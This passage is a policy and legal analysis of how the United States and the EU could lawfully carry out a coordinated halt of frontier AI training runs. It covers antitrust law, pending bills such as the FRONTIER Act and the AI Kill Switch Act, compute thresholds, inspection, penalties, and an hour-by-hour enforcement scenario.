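The critics also say that existing law already allows cooperation against catastrophic risks. Some antitrust experts cited a 2014 official statement that companies may share information about cyberattacks. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver to talk about it. Companies could also describe a proposed arrangement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review, in which the department says whether it intends to sue. As of late 2025, apparently none had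 done so for safety cooperation.

However, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' safety body, told Congress that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation, which is copying a model by training another on its answers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports his testimony and argues that such fears are a central obstacle to collaboration. Neither account is neutral, because the article's authors helped develop the main bill on the subject and the forum's head speaks for companies that would benefit.

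The critics are probably right that AI companies may lawfully talk to each other and share test results. But Lehane's remark and the 2014 statement concern exchanging information, and neither shows that rivals may lawfully agree to stop training.

### Guidance, research ventures and defence agreements

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors. They opened a joint inquiry into replacing them on 23 February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The FTC asked which technologies needed guidance, giving algorithmic pricing and data sharing as examples. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked for guidance on AI safety. The International Center for Law & Economics argued that legal uncertainty does harm mostly by deterring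 companies from starting projects.

The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security when Just Security reviewed the matter, some time after late July. Ferguson may still favour new guidelines, because he voted against withdrawing the old ones (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). But guidelines would not bind courts, private plaintiffs or the states.

Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge joint research projects by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the antitrust agencies can limit damages to the actual loss. Joint safety testing would probably qualify, but a pause probably would not, because the act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products. It also excludes most agreements that restrict a member's other research, and a training pause fits that exclusion even more closely. Felstead suggests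 an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, with a time limit and a review.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers an antitrust defense similar to the oil companies'. If the president finds conditions that may directly threaten national defense, he can approve voluntary agreements between companies, which can then use the defense in antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not work. The government used the section in 2020 for an agreement on medical supplies.

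Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which covers voluntary agreements among companies, suits a pause better than the act's power to allocate materials, because it applies when there may be a threat to national defense rather than a need for goods. An opponent could still argue that a pause does not "help provide for the national defense", as the section requires. Felstead mentions the section only as a subject for further study.

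### The proposed safe harbour

Members of both parties introduced a bill in July 2026 that would expressly protect a pause. The U.S. House bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), went to the Judiciary Committee on 23 July. Google supports the bill, according to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Sen. Adam Schiff's office.

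An earlier draft from June, published by the U.S. House (2026) as a proposed amendment, protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay. The U.S. Senate's version of the July bill protects the agreement itself, including an agreement to delay or limit "development" or "training". The pause must address a listed risk, such as help with biological weapons, loss of human control over a model, or AI that improves itself in a way that makes the other risks likely. A pause to give workers time to adapt would not qualify.

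Under the bill, A, B and C could send the Justice Department a written notice of the danger and the planned restriction, and stop training the same day without approval. If a customer sued, each company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of the arrangement served another purpose. An email in which C's finance director welcomed the savings on computing could seriously weaken C's defense.

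The bill has several weak points:

- It sets no time limit for a pause.
- It says that protected exchanges of information may not become price fixing, market allocation or boycotts, but does not repeat this for coordinated delays. The requirement of an exclusive safety purpose would have to do that work.
- The Justice Department must keep the notices secret and may use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction. Read literally, this would stop it from passing a warning about a dangerous model to the officials responsible for power grids.
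- A court could stop a pause if the attorney general showed that it was likely to increase the listed risks overall. An administration that opposed slowing down could argue that a pause would help China.

Schiff and Senator Jim Banks also offered the proposal as an amendment to the annual defense bill, but the U.S. Senate had filed it only for possible later consideration.

### EU competition law

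An American exemption would not protect a company in Europe. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include agreements to limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment". That wording describes a training pause even more closely than section 1 of the Sherman Act does.

The EU Court of Justice takes a strict view of agreements between competitors to cut capacity. In 2008 it ruled against Irish beef processors who had agreed that some of them would leave the industry to reduce overcapacity. It held that an agreement can have an unlawful object even if it also pursues a legitimate aim. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. So the Commission will punish limits on technical development as well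 as on sales, although the limits in this case made the product worse for the public.

Article 101 allows agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition. Companies must normally judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions. A short pause with published tests might qualify, but an indefinite one would have difficulty meeting the last condition.

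A treaty could help AI companies lawfully agree to pause even before national law implemented it. In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission says that Article 101 does not cover agreements whose only purpose is to make companies comply with precise requirements of a binding treaty that a government has not fully implemented. The passage concerns sustainability and does not mention AI, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

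### Why a binding order is safer

In the fourth version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the law requires developers to pause. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its competitors. The companies would also send their reports to the government and admit its inspectors, so strict verification would not create evidence of a conspiracy.

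EU law leads to a similar result. The Court of Justice has held that Article 101 does not apply when national law requires the conduct and leaves companies no choice, but does apply when the law merely encourages it. A government that wants a halt should therefore order one, since companies that halted at its request could still be liable under Article 101.

Companies may campaign together for such a law. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors from lobbying the government together, even for measures that would reduce competition.

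An order protects companies only for the conduct it requires. If an order stopped training runs above a certain size and the companies privately agreed to stop smaller ones as well, a customer could still sue over that private agreement.

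## Drafting a law for a coordinated AI training halt

Companies take little antitrust risk if they stop training because a statute orders them to, but no country has such a statute. Members of the US Congress have introduced several bills that would do part of what such a statute would do, but none had become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

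### What the bills would let a government order

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, comes closest to giving the government power to stop training. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to the incident in a listed way, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

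The secretary could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment. A final order would require the full finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with a new finding each time. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside verifiers. A verifier that discovered an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the secretary, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

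This power would work against one dangerous model, but it is poorly suited to a coordinated halt. Each order must name the developer and the model and describe the source of the risk, so the secretary would need evidence about every large training run in the country. An international decision to halt would not be grounds for an order.

The bill could even interfere with a later halt law. It would make these orders the only way for any official, including the president, to limit a model's development because of imminent catastrophic risk. Other laws would authorise such action only if they expressly refer to that section. If the FRONTIER Act passes, a later halt law will need to include that reference, or companies will ask a court to block the first order.

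The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give a similar power to the homeland security secretary. After an incident, such as a model resisting shutdown or causing at least 10 deaths, the secretary could order "proportionate" action. The bill's examples are stopping the model from answering users, cutting off access and shutting it down. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not include stopping a training run.

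The bigger obstacle is that the Kill Switch Act covers only companies that offer the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, which excludes a model still in training. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises a related doubt about whether the bill would cover the July breach of Hugging Face, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model, because the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu wanted a vote before January, but in late November the bill was still in committee.

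Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed an immediate pause, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid anyone to train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The pause would start with the act, without requiring an official finding. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), so the domestic pause would begin before those negotiations.

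Other proposals would regulate release or particular kinds of research. The 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of the largest models to submit them for Energy Department testing before release (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The bill could keep a finished model off the market but would not stop anyone from training it. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an outline on 30 November that includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to build its successor (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

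AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress about which of these ideas could become law. Democrats will control both houses from January, but President Trump can veto what they pass. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a new version of the FRONTIER Act, but not the full text (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

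The most detailed draft of an international agreement came in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations (single calculations), monitor smaller ones down to 10²², and track groups of more than about 16 advanced chips. Like the oil treaty, it would bind governments rather than companies.

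### Which training runs to cover

Laws and proposals measure the size of a training run in several ways.

| Law or proposal | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft | 10²⁴ operations | Ban on training |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Presumed systemic risk and extra safety duties |
| US Treasury rule on Chinese AI | 10²⁵ operations | Ban on certain investments |
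| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | 10²⁵ operations | Pause |
| California's 2025 frontier AI law | 10²⁶ operations | Safety plans and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10²⁶ operations | Safety duties and emergency orders |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Computing worth $100 million | Shutdown capability and emergency orders |

If a company has 100,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29 days, one of 10²⁵ about three days and one of 10²⁴ about seven hours. An emergency order can stop a 29-day run before it finishes, but it will usually come too late to stop a seven-hour run. A law with a threshold of 10²⁴ operations therefore has to require companies to ask permission before they start.

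If a law sets its threshold in dollars, the amount of computing needed to reach it changes with prices. At $2 per chip per hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $139 million, so $100 million corresponds to roughly 7 × 10²⁵ operations. If prices halve, $100 million buys twice as much computing, and the law no longer covers some runs it used to.

The wording also has to cover unfinished runs. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A company that is 6 × 10²⁵ operations into a larger run could argue that it does not have a frontier model yet. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, which helps the government, but a halt law should rule out the company's argument. It can cover every run that has passed the threshold or that the developer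 plans to take past it, and require developers to register the planned size before training begins.

The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it. Raising it spares companies whose models have become ordinary. But if better methods produce a dangerous model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it. A halt law should allow the threshold to move in both directions.

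A model's capabilities are a better guide to its danger than the computing power used to train it. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. That test is hard to apply to a model halfway through training, and the developer would run most of the experiments that determine the result. The most workable rule is a threshold for the computing power used in training, plus a power to cover a named smaller model if tests show it has specific dangerous abilities.

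### The finding and the common deadline

The best general design for a trigger, a finding by an accountable official that refers to the international decision, suits a halt too. A drafter could let the president order a halt to covered training runs on finding that:

- the parties to a halt agreement, or the body they set up, have decided on a halt, whether or not the decision is legally binding;
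- the other states in the decision have issued equivalent orders, or will issue them in time for a common deadline.

The second condition protects a country from halting alone, but it could also prevent any halt if every government waits for proof that the others have acted. Governments can avoid this by signing orders that take effect at the same hour and lapse automatically if too few other governments sign.

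The law should also allow a halt without an international decision if a domestic emergency justifies it, as EPCA does for oil. It could use the FRONTIER Act's definition of imminent catastrophic risk, but apply the finding to a class of training runs instead of one model.

The commerce secretary would have more technical staff than the White House, but the president should make the finding on whether other governments are keeping their commitments, because that is a question of foreign policy. A technical agency should certify which training runs the halt covers. Because the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to the president, the halt law would have to provide for judicial review itself.

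### Whom to order

Ordering the developer to halt is the simplest option, because its engineers can save the model and stop the run cleanly. But the developer may refuse, or it may be a foreign company with no staff in the country.

Cloud providers can cut off a customer's access to chips, and their contracts and bills show how many each customer rents. They cannot always see what a customer is computing, so a provider acting alone might interrupt work unrelated to AI training, such as a weather forecast. A data centre owner knows even less and may control little more than the building and its power, and switching off the power would cut off every other tenant.

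California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a covered model's training before they were allowed to start it. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed the same ability for the resources their customers used. An order under the FRONTIER Act binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and helps them break it. A cloud provider that has received a copy of the order is therefore bound only if it helps the developer continue the training run.

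A halt law should order the developer to stop the training run. If the developer has not confirmed the stop by the deadline, its cloud provider or data centre owner should have to suspend the chips listed for that run. The law should cover every large run on chips inside the country, whoever owns the model, and every run that a domestic company directs abroad. Each registered developer and provider also needs a contact who can be reached at any hour, just as countries must keep an office reachable for WHO.

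### Hours to comply, saved models and safety work

Developers save copies of the model at regular intervals during large training runs because hardware often fails, so they can stop a run within hours and lose little work. The Kill Switch Act requires compliance "as soon as practicable", and the FRONTIER Act leaves the deadline to be set in each order. A fixed limit is better for a coordinated halt, since other governments need to know when to expect confirmation. Six hours after the order is served seems enough for a developer that has rehearsed a shutdown, and the ban on starting new runs can apply at once.

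The government then has to decide what happens to the half-trained model. Deleting it would make a quick restart impossible, but it would also destroy evidence and make a mistaken order more damaging. The Kill Switch Act requires companies to preserve the model's weights and operating records, which is the better choice. A saved model can still be stolen or secretly trained further, so the law should require the company to encrypt it and deposit part of the key with an independent party.

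The order should also cover internal use, because a company could use an unfinished model to help design its successor. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, new versions made by fine-tuning the model or merging it with another, and later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs.

A halt should still allow testing, which does not change a model's weights, because outside researchers may need to study the model that caused the halt. Repairs are harder to exempt because they often involve more training. Sanders and Casar's pause would forbid companies to modify or fine-tune covered systems, which, read literally, could stop them from repairing a model that hackers had learned to misuse. A halt law could permit registered repairs that use up to 1 per cent of the threshold, or 10²⁴ operations if the threshold is 10²⁶. The limit has to apply to each model's total, because a hundred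 such repairs would use as much computation as a banned run.

Stopping training frees chips for other research, and experiments on small models can still show a company how to build a better large one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute therefore proposes restricting some research too. In the United States, a ban on research would be harder to defend than a ban on large training runs, because it could restrict publishing and so conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech.

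### Inspection

Other governments will want more than a company's word that it has stopped training. Congress dealt with a similar problem in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which lets international inspectors, accompanied by US officials, enter private chemical plants.

U.S. officials first ask the plant's owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government can get an administrative warrant. It has to show that the treaty covers the plant and that inspectors chose it on neutral grounds, but it does not have to suspect a crime. If another country accuses the United States of breaking the treaty and demands a "challenge inspection", the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. An accusation from abroad may not amount to probable cause, so inspectors could be kept out in the case that worries other countries most.

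The 1998 act also lets a company sue the United States for damages if an inspector leaks its trade secrets. AI developers would want the same protection, since an inspector who copied a model's weights would take the product of the whole training run.

Another provision lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives governments no right to refuse a challenge inspection. This is a bad model for a training halt, because if the United States kept the exception for data centres, China could claim one too.

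The convention's timetable is also too slow. After a challenge team arrives in the country, the government can take up to 108 hours to let it into the site. In that time the company with 100,000 chips could complete about 16 per cent of a run of 10²⁶ operations. A halt law should make consent to inspection a condition of registering a large run, keep a judge on call for administrative warrants, and give inspectors access within 24 hours.

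Inspectors would learn little from power use alone, because the chips may be processing customers' requests. Inspectors would have to compare the chips' activity logs with the register and check that the saved model had not changed since the company reported stopping training.

### Penalties

The Kill Switch Act sets a fine of up to $20 million a day for breaking an emergency order, and the FRONTIER Act sets one of up to $10 million a day. The FRONTIER Act's category of "very large" developers starts at $10 billion of AI development spending over three years. Thirty days of its maximum fine would come to $300 million, or 3 per cent of that threshold, and a company close to an important breakthrough might pay rather than comply.

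Two other provisions of the FRONTIER Act would deter companies more. Anyone who deliberately breaks an order could face up to ten years in prison, and a court must order compliance without requiring the usual proof of irreparable harm. A halt law should include both and set its fines as a share of turnover.

Offences that carry prison terms need narrow definitions. In 1998 Congress copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's very broad definition of a chemical weapon into criminal law. Prosecutors later used that law to charge a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on the door of her husband's lover. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the law did not cover her conduct. A drafter who copies a treaty's definition of "superintelligence" into a criminal offence risks a similar ruling.

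### Cooperation, contracts and compensation

Developers may need to discuss how to stop training at the same time and which tests would let them restart. The halt law should include an antitrust defense for approved discussions, modelled on the one for oil companies. It should also excuse companies that break a contract because of a halt order, without requiring a separate declaration of emergency.

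If a training halt leaves 100,000 chips idle for 90 days, and each rents for $2 an hour, someone will lose $432 million. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, but a temporary ban on using property often does not count as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that bans on building around Lake Tahoe that together lasted 32 months were not automatically takings.

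Congress could probably refuse to compensate companies for their losses from a halt. This would save money and avoid rewarding companies for running dangerous projects. But a company that expects to lose hundreds of millions of dollars will fight the order in court, and a small developer with one product may not survive it. Full compensation would make compliance easier, but it would give officials a financial reason to delay a halt or lift it early. It could also pay large companies more than they lose, because they can use the idle chips to serve existing customers.

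A reasonable compromise is for the government to rent chips that have no other permitted use and lend them to safety researchers. Hardship payments could go to developers that would otherwise fail. The German court that reviewed oil stockholding objected to the lack of a hardship rule for small importers, and small AI developers would have a similar complaint.

### Court review, expiry and lifting

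Under the FRONTIER Act, one federal court in Washington would hear all challenges to emergency orders and set a schedule within 10 days. Filing a case would not suspend the order. Until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds, but the company could ask the secretary for a hearing. The Kill Switch Act gives a company 48 hours to petition the secretary, who has five days to answer. If the secretary does not answer, the petition fails, and the company can go to a federal appeals court.

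Both bills rightly keep the order in force during a challenge, since a training run could finish before the court ruled. But 45 days without ordinary court review is too long for an order that could ruin a company. A halt law could guarantee a hearing within seven days and let the judge narrow the order for one company without suspending it for all.

The order should lapse after 30 days unless Congress approves it. The FRONTIER Act requires no congressional vote, so a secretary could renew orders indefinitely as long as each renewal was based on current facts.

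Several proposals would make a halt hard to end. Sanders and Casar's pause lasts until the new department is fully staffed, so a president could prolong it by leaving posts empty. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also proposed a moratorium on building AI data centres that could end only when Congress passed a law expressly ending it (Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*).

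The FRONTIER Act handles this better by requiring every order to state the conditions for lifting it and requiring the secretary to lift it when the company meets them. A coordinated halt also needs a common restart hour, because the first country to restart gains a lead and the others will hurry to follow. If another party is cheating, the president should be able to end the halt sooner, after notifying the other governments.

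### Objections

A president could use the power against a company he dislikes. The June 2026 order against Anthropic makes this a practical concern, because the administration was already fighting the company in court when it cut off access to the two models. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might legitimately have restricted the models, but imagines a president who approves a company in which his family has invested and blocks its competitor. It wants any such power to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

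Letting Congress override a halt order is a weak safeguard, since the president could veto the override. It is safer to make the order lapse unless Congress approves it. The best protection is to let the president halt only a class of training runs, defined by size, so that he cannot stop one company without stopping its rivals. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the secretary must pick a particular developer to halt. The secretary must give written reasons and inform Congress within three days, but does not need the agreement of his own technical experts.

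Other critics object to legislating before any agreement exists, because Congress would be guessing at the terms. The power might also go unused for years, or a president might be tempted to use it for something else. Even Khanna, who wants a US–China treaty with pauses and mandatory kill switches, said in December that a comprehensive treaty "will not happen tomorrow" (IANS's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*).

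The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until 18 months later, and inspections of American chemical companies began only in 2000. A three-year delay would make an AI halt pointless. To avoid one, Congress can pass the registration and inspection rules now, along with a halt power that takes effect only when the president notifies Congress of an agreement. Details that depend on the treaty, such as the threshold, can go in a schedule that is easy to amend. The power to act in a purely domestic emergency could start immediately.

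The hardest objection to a halt is that others will keep training. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Some of the experts who spoke to Nolan suggest an arrangement like nuclear arms control, in which each side accepts limits and can check the other. A reciprocal finding, short orders and a right to restart reduce the damage if a rival breaks its promise, but they do not help detect a secret training run. With 100,000 hidden chips, a cheating state could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month, so the case for a long halt depends on whether inspectors could find a data centre of that size. A halt of a few weeks after a serious accident requires much less trust.

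### From a decision to a confirmed stop

Suppose five states, including the United States, have an agreement with a council that can declare a halt. Congress has passed a law with the clauses recommended here and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Three companies are training models above that size in the United States:

- Company A has its own data centre in Texas. Its run is 95 per cent complete and has about 35 hours left.
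- Company B is halfway through a run on its own chips in a rented building in Ohio.
- Company C is foreign and rents chips from an American cloud provider. Its run began last week.

The council votes at noon on a Saturday and sets a common deadline of midnight.

| Hour | What happens | What a missing clause would cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The council votes for a halt | With no agreed voting procedure, governments negotiate for days |
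| 1 | The US duty officer receives the decision | Without a contact at all hours, it waits until Monday |
| 2 | The technical agency lists the three runs from its register | Without a register, officials must survey the industry, which took about 90 days in 2023–2024 |
| 5 | The president signs the finding | If the law requires proof of danger for each model, officials need days or weeks |
| 6 | Officials serve the order on the companies, the cloud provider and the Ohio landlord | If companies have a right to a hearing first, at least several days |
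| 7 | Engineers from the three companies discuss the shutdown, with an official present | Without an antitrust defense, lawyers may keep them off the call for a day |
| 8 | Company C asks a court to suspend the order, which stays in force | If filing a case suspends the order, C trains until the judge rules |
| 11 | Company A saves its model, stops and reports a digital fingerprint of the saved copy | If the law covers only models already past 10²⁶ operations, A claims that its run is exempt and finishes |
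| 12 | Company B stops, and C does not confirm by the deadline | With no fixed deadline, officials cannot tell when C is in breach |
| 14 | The cloud provider suspends C's chips and keeps the last saved copy | Without a backup duty, the government needs a court order, which takes a day or more |
| 20 | Inspectors enter the sites of A and B and the cloud provider with their consent | Without consent as a condition of registration, they need three warrants |
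| 26 | A judge issues a warrant for C's American office, which had refused entry | Without a warrant procedure, inspectors wait outside for days |
| 34 | Inspectors confirm all three stops, and the United States informs the council | If the law forbids sharing company data abroad, the other governments have only an American promise |

Company A stopped with about 24 hours of training left. If the lack of any one clause had delayed that stop by a full day, the company would have finished the model before it had to stop. Company C caused more trouble, but its run had three weeks left, so a day's delay would have mattered much less.

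The inspectors at Company A compare the saved model with the fingerprint from hour 11 and find no change. By then the company's chips are heavily used again, answering customers' questions with an older model, as the order allows. On Monday Company C's lawyers get a hearing date for the following Friday, and the president sends the finding to Congress, which has until day 30 to approve the order. Company A's model stays encrypted and 5 per cent short of completion until the order lapses or the president lifts it.
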